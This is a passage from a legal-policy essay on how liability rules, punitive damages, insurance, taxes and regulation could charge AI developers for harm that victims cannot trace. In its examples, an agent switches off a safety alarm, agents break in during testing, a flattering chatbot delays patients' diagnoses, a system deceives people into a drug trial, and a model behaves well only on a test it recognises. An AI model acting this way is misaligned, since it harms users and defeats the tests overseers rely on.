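The flooded householders would benefit most from these rules. An agent that switches off a safety alarm has obviously malfunctioned, so a court would presume that it was defective. Flooding is also typical of what happens when a pump runs without its alarm, so the developer would then have to show that the main would have burst anyway.

The same presumptions help the patients much less, because the patients must first establish that the chatbot's excessive agreement is a defect. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the availability of a franker chatbot is not enough. A 2015 ruling on pacemakers, described in Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, does help them. The Court of Justice held that a device could be defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the particular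 device was faulty. A disposition is present in every copy of a model, so evidence about the model as a whole should be enough to prove the defect in each case.

It is harder to predict whether a court would presume causation. A late diagnosis is the kind of harm to expect from a chatbot that reassures people too readily, so a court might presume the link for all 6,000 claimants in the small-effect example. But the recitals describe the presumption as applying when the defect typically causes such damage, and five in six of these late diagnoses had other causes. A court that focused on this figure could refuse the presumption to every claimant.

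Even if the court grants the presumption, the developer can respond with the same study that proved the general effect. The study shows an 83.3 per cent chance that something else delayed any given patient. That figure should rebut the presumption unless the patient has evidence about their own case, such as a cancelled appointment. A presumption is most valuable when evidence is missing or evenly balanced, but here there is good evidence about the group, and it favours the developer in each individual claim.

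The rule for excessively difficult cases would not help here either, because a one-in-six chance is not "likely" in any ordinary sense. The rule could help when the effect is larger. A 60 per cent chance may not be enough to prove causation in a country that demands near-certainty, but a court there could presume causation from it under Article 10.

Evidence about the individual claimant may count for more in Europe than it once did. In a 2017 case that Mondaq also discusses, a man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. The Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer both a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even though scientists had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. It did not let them presume causation automatically from a fixed list of facts. A patient who cancelled an appointment minutes after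 reading a chatbot's reassurance has similar evidence about their own case.

Researchers at the European Commission argued for easing the burden of proof while legislators were considering the new rules. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) worked through imagined accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They concluded that when a system is opaque and unpredictable, an expert might be unable to establish causation even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs. The presumptions suit these cases, which concern why a machine did something harmful. Explaining why a person did not call a doctor is a different problem, which would remain even if the machine were completely transparent.

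### Progress in the member states

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The original text applied to products placed on the market after that date, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. The old directive still governs earlier products, but a model released earlier could come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it, because the European Parliament and Council treat such an update as a new release.

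Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from June 2026, found the 27 member states at markedly different stages of transposing the directive. It listed Hungary, which adopted its law in December 2025, as finished. A business group had asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10, fearing that national courts would apply the presumptions differently. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

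Delay matters to claimants because a directive binds governments, and an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured there would have to rely on the old Austrian act, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of harm for which national law allowed such claims. Its central provision was a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system to produce a harmful output, or to fail to produce a necessary one.

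The presumption applied only if three conditions were met: the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the claimant had proved that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, the court also had to find the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

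This rule could have helped the man in the drain case, because the court could have presumed the link between the missing tests and the dangerous answer. The proposal would have done almost nothing for the late-diagnosed patient, who would still have had to prove that the answer caused the delay.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement between the member states and the Parliament. It said it would consider whether to propose something else. The announcement came during a wider effort to reduce regulation. Opponents of the proposal had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act made another law unnecessary.

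The agent break-ins of 2026 have reopened the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interviewer and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal, including responsibility for harm that occurs during testing. The Product Liability Directive covers a system that a company first uses commercially within the EU, even if the company never sells it, but not a model that an American developer is still testing in the United States. Later in October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the parties that usually support the Commission's president were divided over whether to bring the rules back.

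### What each rule leaves the claimant to prove

Each rule fills a different gap in the evidence and helps only claimants who have that gap. The table compares the rules, using the late diagnosis to test whether each one helps with a disposition.

| Rule | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes or divides | Gap it fills | Help with the late diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative liability | Every defendant acted wrongfully, and one of them caused the injury | Each is responsible unless it proves otherwise | Which defendant | Only if some chatbot provably caused the delay |
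| Market-share liability | This type of product caused the injury | Damages follow each company's sales | Which defendant | Only if some chatbot provably caused the delay |
| Liability for raising a risk | The defendant wrongfully added to the risk from the agent that caused the disease | Full damages for mesothelioma, a share for other diseases | Which exposure, even if some exposures were innocent | None unless courts extend it to unlike causes |
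| Proportional liability | The probability of causation | Damages are multiplied by the probability | Whether the product caused this harm | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | Damage, and facts that support a presumption | The defect, the causal link or both | Mainly whether the defect mattered | Little when the effect is small |
| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Fault, and damage caused by the output | The fault influenced the output | Whether the carelessness mattered | Almost none |

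Proportional liability is the only rule in the table that deals directly with a small effect spread over many people. Like the others, it requires the claimant to have a legally recognised injury and to suspect its source. A person who becomes less willing to apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot has no injury to sue over, and someone with a recognised injury may never suspect the chatbot.

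This reduces what proportional liability achieves in practice. If only 600 of the 6,000 late-diagnosed patients suspect the chatbot and sue, the developer pays $6 million for $60 million of harm. Ben-Shahar describes a more radical proposal that would let everyone exposed to a risk recover their expected loss without waiting to see whether they fall ill. They would still need to know that a product had exposed them.

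### Objections to easing the proof

Proportional liability pays many people whom the defendant did not harm and underpays everyone it did. The legal scholar David Kaye defended the ordinary test on this ground, and Ben-Shahar summarises his argument, which compares the total mistaken payments under each rule. In the small-effect example, the ordinary test wrongly denies $60,000 to each of 1,000 people, an error of $60 million. Proportional liability leaves those people $50,000 short each and gives $10,000 to each of 5,000 people whom the chatbot did not harm, so its errors total $100 million.

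Shavell answers that deterrence depends on the total damages a developer pays, and proportional liability gets that total right. Under the ordinary test, every error in this example favours the developer. The ordinary test also compensates people the defendant did not harm, including 5,000 in the large-effect example. Kaye's calculation is a good reason to prefer the ordinary test if the aim is to decide each claim correctly, but a weak one if the aim is to make developers pay for the harm their models' dispositions cause.

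Another objection is that market-share liability charges the wrong firm. A developer that has spent heavily on making its model less flattering would pay the same share as a rival of equal size that had not. The developer would also gain only part of the benefit of its own precautions. Suppose a company with 20 per cent of the market could prevent $20 million of harm by spending $10 million. Its share of the damages would fall by only $4 million, so it would not spend the money.

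Lior defends the rule by arguing that companies in the same industry learn from one another's products and work to the same safety standards, so they are all partly responsible for a flawed product. This argument is more persuasive for a weakness that every model shares than for one that a company has largely removed from its own model. Weighting each company's share by the measured risk of its model would answer much of this objection, if courts trusted the measurements. A company could also escape liability by using its logs to prove that its model was not involved.

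These rules may also weaken the incentive to find better evidence. The law professor Saul Levmore argues that claimants have less reason to identify who harmed them if they can collect a share anyway than if they would otherwise recover nothing. Ben-Shahar notes that the argument reverses when the defendant is better placed to produce the evidence, as AI developers usually are. Ariel Porat and Alex Stein would go further and make a party liable for uncertainty that it created or had the best opportunity to prevent. A developer that erased its chat logs could then be liable for making the claims impossible to resolve.

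The most practical difficulty with proportional liability is the number of claims. All 6,000 patients would have a claim, even without the personal evidence they would need under the ordinary test, and the court must calculate a probability instead of deciding only whether it exceeds 50 per cent. Each patient would receive $10,000, which could easily be less than the cost of the expert witnesses. Class actions and fixed scales of damages would reduce the cost, because the parties would argue about the study once and apply the result to everyone.

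Businesses see such group claims as a danger in themselves. BVMed (2026), a German association of medical technology companies, warned its members to expect significantly more of them as the new product liability rules take effect, collective actions become easier and outside investors finance lawsuits. A developer facing thousands of weak claims might settle them to avoid the legal costs, even if it had a good defence. Courts could reduce that risk by requiring a sound study of general causation before allowing a group claim to proceed. Patients harmed by a disposition that nobody had studied would then have to wait for such a study before their group claim could go ahead.

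## What developers are led to do when untraced harms go uncharged

Strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent traceable harm but none to prevent harm that can't be traced. The developer may still try to prevent such harm out of conscience or to protect its reputation. But when it has to choose between two precautions, it has a financial reason to choose the one that prevents more successful claims, even if the other would prevent more injuries.

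### Two precautions

Suppose a model does $200 million of harm a year. Victims can trace $40 million of it, mainly because the model's agents leave logs when they damage computer systems. The other $160 million comes from the model's tendency to agree too readily with users, and none of those victims can prove that the model caused their loss.

The developer can take one or both of two precautions. Precaution A blocks the agents' most dangerous commands. It costs $10 million a year and halves the traceable harm. Precaution B retrains the model and tests it for much longer. It costs $60 million a year and halves both kinds of harm.

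The table gives yearly totals in millions of dollars. The cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus all remaining harm. The developer's cost is the cost of the precautions plus damages.

| Precautions | Traceable harm left | Untraced harm left | Cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost with damages multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 160 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
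| A | 20 | 160 | 190 | 30 | 110 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| A and B | 10 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 120 |

B costs $60 million and prevents $100 million of harm, or $90 million if the developer has already adopted A, so it is worth adopting either way. A strictly liable developer adopts only A, which costs $10 million and saves it $20 million in damages. Adding B would then save it only another $10 million in damages, less than B costs.

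Since victims can trace a fifth of the harm, a court might multiply every award by five. A developer that took no precautions would then pay for the full $200 million of harm. But the developer would still adopt only A, because adding B would prevent another $10 million of traceable harm and so save $50 million in damages, which is less than B costs.

The multiplier of five was correct only until the developer adopted A. After that, $180 million of harm remains and victims can trace $20 million of it, so the correct multiplier is nine. If the court recalculates it, B saves the developer $90 million and is worth buying. The court needs an estimate of how much harm the untraced victims suffer to do this, but it does not need to know who they are. Proportional liability would produce the same bill without a multiplier, but only if everyone who might have been harmed sued.

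### Reasons to avoid evidence

A developer can also reduce its bill by making harm harder to trace. Suppose it deletes its logs sooner, which makes half of the traceable harm untraceable. This prevents no injuries, but it cuts the developer's damages under strict liability from $40 million to $20 million. With a fixed multiplier of five, the developer saves $100 million instead of $20 million, so the multiplier makes destroying evidence more profitable. Recalculating the multiplier would raise it to ten and remove the gain.

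Ramakrishnan calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, partly because a company that tests its model creates records that a claimant's lawyers can use. The records may show that the model can cause a particular injury and that the company knew it, which could expose the company to punitive damages as well as compensation. In a negligence case, the company can at least cite the same tests as evidence that it took care.

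Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at most. A claimant no longer needs evidence of carelessness, but such evidence can still increase what a jury awards for pain and suffering and lead to punitive damages. Evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the company, because the claimant has little else to prove.

Makers of toxic products have faced similar incentives. Wagner (2024), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that companies can avoid lawsuits by controlling the research on their products, because claimants need that research even to allege causation. A manufacturer may face ruinous claims if it studies a chemical's long-term effects and discovers a hazard, but it faces almost no penalty if it never studies them.

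The comparison with AI is good but not exact. Outsiders can study a chatbot far more easily than a chemical that takes decades to cause disease. Cheng and colleagues, for example, tested eleven models for flattery. But only the developer can easily find out how its users fared after millions of real conversations. Companies also do not always choose ignorance. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for break-ins and published what it found. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies are not driven purely by self-interest, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

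### Open weights

Choosing how to release a model raises the same problem. Suppose a developer can offer a model through its own servers, where misuse would cause an expected $50 million of harm, or publish the weights, where it would cause $100 million. With server logs, victims can prove which model the attacker used for 90 per cent of the harm. If the weights are published, victims don't have those logs and can prove it for 10 per cent.

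A strictly liable developer expects to pay $45 million if it runs the model on its own servers and $10 million if it publishes the weights. Publishing the weights therefore saves the developer $35 million, even though it does twice as much harm.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence supplies a counterweight, because a jury may find it careless to publish the weights without a good reason. If the jury would regard the server release as careful, the developer expects to pay nothing for that release and $10 million for publishing, so it has a reason to keep the model on its servers. Strict liability removes this advantage because the developer would have to pay for either release.

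Negligence gives the developer some reason not to publish, but a weak one, because a claimant must still prove which model the attacker used, and so publishing costs the developer only a tenth of the harm. If open release would bring in more than $10 million of extra business, the developer publishes under either rule. If a jury would consider both releases careless, the developer faces the same $45 million and $10 million as under strict liability.

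Weil's plan for compulsory insurance offers a partial answer. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price or the developer's investors set aside enough money. The developer would therefore have a reason to test the model and show the insurer the results. But the insurer would want to know about claims likely to succeed, and it would have no reason to ask for logs that would help more claims succeed.

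Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers who failed to look for the harm they caused, disclose it, or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. These penalties would make ignorance more expensive, but they apply only after somebody has won a case, so a developer whose model causes only untraceable harm would never pay them.

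### Punitive damages for harm that escapes liability

In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that courts seeking to deter harmful conduct should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. They calculate total damages by dividing the harm by the probability that the injurer will have to pay for it. If a company pays for only one injury in five, it should pay five times the loss in that case, with one-fifth of the total as ordinary compensation and the rest as punitive damages.

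The court has to know how often such harms escape liability. In the two-precaution example, the probability of paying falls from one in five to one in nine when the developer adopts precaution A. The formula therefore gives the right incentive only if the court uses the probability that applies after each precaution.

American law restricts this use of punitive damages. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, which a claimant may be unable to prove against a developer that was merely unlucky. The Supreme Court has also held that an award far out of proportion to the compensation can violate the Constitution. It has refused to set a fixed constitutional limit but has indicated that it will uphold few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, a maritime case, it went further and limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensation.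 *Punitive Damages by Numbers* criticises that limit as lacking a sound scientific basis, because the Court derived it from the median ratio in samples of past verdicts.

A total multiplier of nine means a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of eight to one, which a court might just uphold. If victims could trace only one harm in fifty, the ratio would have to be forty-nine to one.

Multipliers also have no effect unless at least one claim succeeds. In the small-effect example, if none of the 6,000 patients has any evidence beyond the group evidence, the developer pays nothing, whatever the multiplier. When some claims succeed, the extra money normally goes to the people who proved their losses, and the untraced victims still receive nothing.

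### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil would use punitive damages to charge for the risk of a catastrophe that could have happened and would have been too large for anyone to pay for. Polinsky and Shavell's formula instead covers harm that has already happened.

His main example is an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Dividing it among the participants adds $20 million to each award, which is 200 times the compensation for the harm they each suffered.

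In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says the jury would have to estimate how much risk the developer should have recognised in the system when it chose to deploy it, not the overall probability that AI will cause human extinction. The way the system failed would be evidence, but the jury should not rely on it too heavily, because the developer did not know the system would fail that way. Experts for each side would testify.

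A tenfold error in the estimated risk would lower each participant's punitive award to $2 million or raise it to $200 million. AXRP's guest is not very worried about such errors, as long as they do not lean in one direction, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay on average. This reasoning assumes that developers can pay the highest awards, but awards of $200 million each would total $20 billion, which would bankrupt some companies. Because those companies could not pay the high awards in full, the high awards would no longer make up for the low ones, and the average payment would fall short of the true risk.

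The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a stricter formula, in which damages rise with the number of items a case meets on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. The formula would limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil objects that it is arbitrary and that many items, such as whether a system improves itself, do not have a yes-or-no answer. He would accept a fixed formula from a legislature if somebody devised a good enough one.

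### When preventing small harms leaves the large risk

Weil's proposal is that punitive damages should apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. He explained in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might otherwise eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

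In the drug trial, a cheap check on consent forms might protect the participants but leave the system just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. In that case, under his condition, the jury should award little or nothing for the larger risk. If the only good way to protect the participants was to make the system more honest, the jury should award the full amount.

The break-ins of 2026 show how hard this condition could be to satisfy. Isolating tests from the internet would do much to prevent another accident during testing, but it does not change how the model behaves when a customer gives it internet access. A developer threatened with punitive damages for such break-ins would isolate its tests first and might see no need to do more.

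The condition prevents courts from rewarding the wrong precaution without making developers adopt the right one. If a cheap fix prevents the small accidents, the developer faces no claims to which a court could add the cost of the large risk. Weil acknowledges this problem, and also that warning accidents may be rare to begin with, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. The break-ins support him on the second point, since they show that advanced models can cause limited harm before they cause a disaster.

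Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises further objections to such punitive damages. They would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Harms closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and courts would estimate the relationship inconsistently. The awards would also be a very indirect signal about what to fix, so a company might spend its money on better lawyers instead.

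Weil responds to doubts about the estimates by pointing out that every policy on AI risk depends on some view of how large the risk is. A jury has evidence of an actual failure, while a regulator writing rules in advance does not. His answer is persuasive for catastrophic risks, but it does not help the late-diagnosed patients. His punitive damages are for uninsurable catastrophes, and the patients' harm is actual and insurable.

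### Insolvency

Ramakrishnan uses an example of three safety regimes to show that strict liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. It also gives the developer no reason to make such a disaster smaller. In another of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one.

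He also worries that after a disaster, while the lawsuits are still in progress, a developer that expects to go bankrupt may take even greater risks, since it has little left to lose and only an enormous profit could save it. He thinks any form of liability can have this effect, and that it would be especially dangerous if the developer responded by racing faster towards more powerful AI.

Some developers could pay larger damages than others before becoming insolvent. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, but that it would probably bankrupt many smaller AI companies. The leading start-ups have grown quickly since then. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026),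 put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Even so, no company could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would set the amount of cover based on the worst harm a model might do, and an insurer would set the premium. He expects insurers to be more cautious than developers who think the risks are exaggerated. According to the announcement of a talk he gave in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026), he was still proposing this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages.

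Liability insurance covers only what the developer legally owes, so insurers need to predict how many claims will succeed and how much they will cost, not how much harm the model does. In the two-precaution example, the insurer expects to pay $40 million a year. It might insist on A, which halves its payments, but like an uninsured developer, it would not pay for B. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that report, makes the general point that insurance without liability probably will not make companies bear the costs they create. Trout likewise doubts that developers would be liable for many harms that arise from several AI systems interacting, because causation is so hard to attribute.

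Insurance is better suited to traceable disasters that a developer might not be able to pay for. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks an insurance requirement could make the industry safer if legislators designed it well. In Trout's view, it should apply only to a few major developers and focus on catastrophes, which existing policies largely exclude. It should also bar developers from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent, since such an insurer would do little to challenge the parent's decisions.

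Trout would prefer one specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Competing insurers have less reason to invest in safety research, because once a customer becomes safer, a rival can offer it lower premiums. His model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) presents insurance as a complement to regulation, since insurers' work on risks and safer designs would make it easier to regulate well.

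Strict liability gives an insurer that covers the whole industry better incentives than negligence does. Under negligence, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so the insurer can reduce its payouts by keeping safety standards low. Under strict liability, it pays for traceable harm whatever the standards are, so it can reduce its payouts only by reducing the harm or making it harder to trace.

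Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much less hopeful because of the history of cyber insurance. Victims did not have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details and based most premiums on revenue or industry. Companies that improved their security often saved little on premiums. Insurers also brought in lawyers, who sometimes kept details of an attack out of the record so that claimants could not use them.

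Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because a victim and its insurer may never learn that an attacker used AI. This is a serious objection to relying on insurers to discover untraced harm. It is weaker for accidents that are easy to observe, such as self-driving car crashes, which they accept insurers may be able to price. Several start-ups are also competing to help insurers price these risks, according to a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI and written by an employee of one of the new AI insurance firms.

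Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance. If developers also insure against the same injuries, they pass the cost on in their prices, and the public pays for cover twice. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off unless it made products safer by enough to justify the extra insurance. Several states, including California and New York, also do not let insurers cover punitive damages. A legislature that adopted both of Weil's proposals would have to decide whether to change that rule.

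### A tax on risk

Unlike a court, a tax authority can charge a developer for harm even if no claim ever succeeds. If the tax in the two-precaution example equalled the remaining untraced harm, and the developer still paid damages for the traceable part, its costs would match the costs to society and it would adopt B. To set the tax, the authority would need the same estimate of untraced harm as a court that recalculated its multiplier.

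Weil favours a carbon tax but objects that a tax on the size of AI models would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. He adds that if officials could measure a model's risk accurately before release, they could decide whether to allow it, though a tax might still be useful when they were unsure of the model's benefits.

The early American nuclear industry illustrates Trout's concern. The government promised to cover the largest losses from an accident and charged each plant a fee based on its maximum power output. Trout notes that the only safety measure this fee could have encouraged was building smaller plants.

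Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme for AI with fees based on risk. Developers would pay for each training run above a threshold, and the government would set the fee by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this gives each respondent a reason to answer truthfully if most others do. A developer would still want to understate its own risks, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when calculating its fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

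Both writers are mainly concerned with catastrophes, which are hard to estimate because they have not happened. Untraced everyday harm may be easier to tax. In the small-effect example, the chatbot does $60 million of harm across 50 million users, so the tax would be $1.20 per user. Halving the effect would reduce the developer's tax to 60 cents per user, and no one would have to identify which patients were harmed.

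But the authority would need a sound study of the effect and regular measurements of each model. A developer might train its model to behave well only on the official test, particularly if the model can recognise the test. Officials would also have to decide whether to compare the chatbot with no chatbot, which might suggest a subsidy, or with a franker one, which would suggest a tax.

### No-fault funds

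A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The best-known American example is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 and funds with a tax on each vaccine dose. The programme has an official list of injuries, each with a time limit. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, for example, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. People whose injuries are not on the list still have to prove causation.

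To copy this for AI, officials would need to know which injuries to list and what evidence of exposure to require. A listed injury might be a late cancer diagnosis after a logged conversation in which a chatbot advised waiting. Such a rule would compensate patients who delayed because of the advice, but also many who would have waited anyway. If all 6,000 patients in the small-effect example qualified for full compensation, the fund would pay $360 million for $60 million of harm. It could instead pay each patient a sixth of their loss.

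*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that many scholars support no-fault compensation where AI makes causation hard to prove and many parties share responsibility. Far fewer want governments to bear the whole cost. Critics fear that the public would cover the losses while companies kept the profits, and that countries might compete to offer the weakest rules. One alternative is to copy nuclear insurance, with private insurers paying first, national funds covering larger losses, and countries jointly guaranteeing the rest.

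Trout argues that national compensation funds with flat fees give companies the weakest incentives of any form of insurance. His example is the American fund for oil spills, which charges a fixed tax per barrel. If such a fund replaced lawsuits in the two-precaution example, the developer would adopt neither A nor B, because neither would reduce its payments. Officials could avoid this by keeping liability for traceable harm and charging each developer according to the measured risk of its models. The fund would then compensate patients, and the charge would work like the tax on risk.

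### Regulation before release

A regulator could order the developer to adopt B. It would need evidence that the model causes harm and that B reduces that harm enough to justify the cost, but it would not have to show who was harmed, because regulators need to show only general causation.

Weil doubts that regulators know enough to choose the right precautions. The leading developers understand their models better than any agency does, and even they do not know how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Regulation can enforce established practices, he argues, but it gives companies little reason to invent better ones. Strict liability lets each developer look for the cheapest way to reduce the damages it must pay.

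This argument is strong for traceable harm, because the developer learns from each successful claim what its model has done and how much the harm cost. Untraced harm produces no such claims. The developer will not look for cheaper ways to prevent it unless somebody first estimates its size and charges for it, so liability loses much of its advantage over regulation.

Ramakrishnan concludes that governments must require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and must give officials or independent experts the power to check. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour mandatory reporting, of the kind in California's 2025 frontier AI law, because it would give insurers and regulators data they lack. Requiring logging and testing would counteract developers' incentive to remain ignorant of risks, although a company might still design its tests to find as little as possible.

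Weil accepts that other policies must fill some gaps. He suggests that open-source releases may need direct regulation. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, he explains that liability does not solve the shortage of safety research, since much of the benefit goes to companies that did not pay for it. His main condition, as he told AXRP, is that new regulations should expressly preserve tort claims. Regulation and liability can also support each other. If a regulator ordered a study of late diagnoses among chatbot users, patients could use it to prove general causation, and those with a log or a cancelled appointment would have a better chance of proving the rest.
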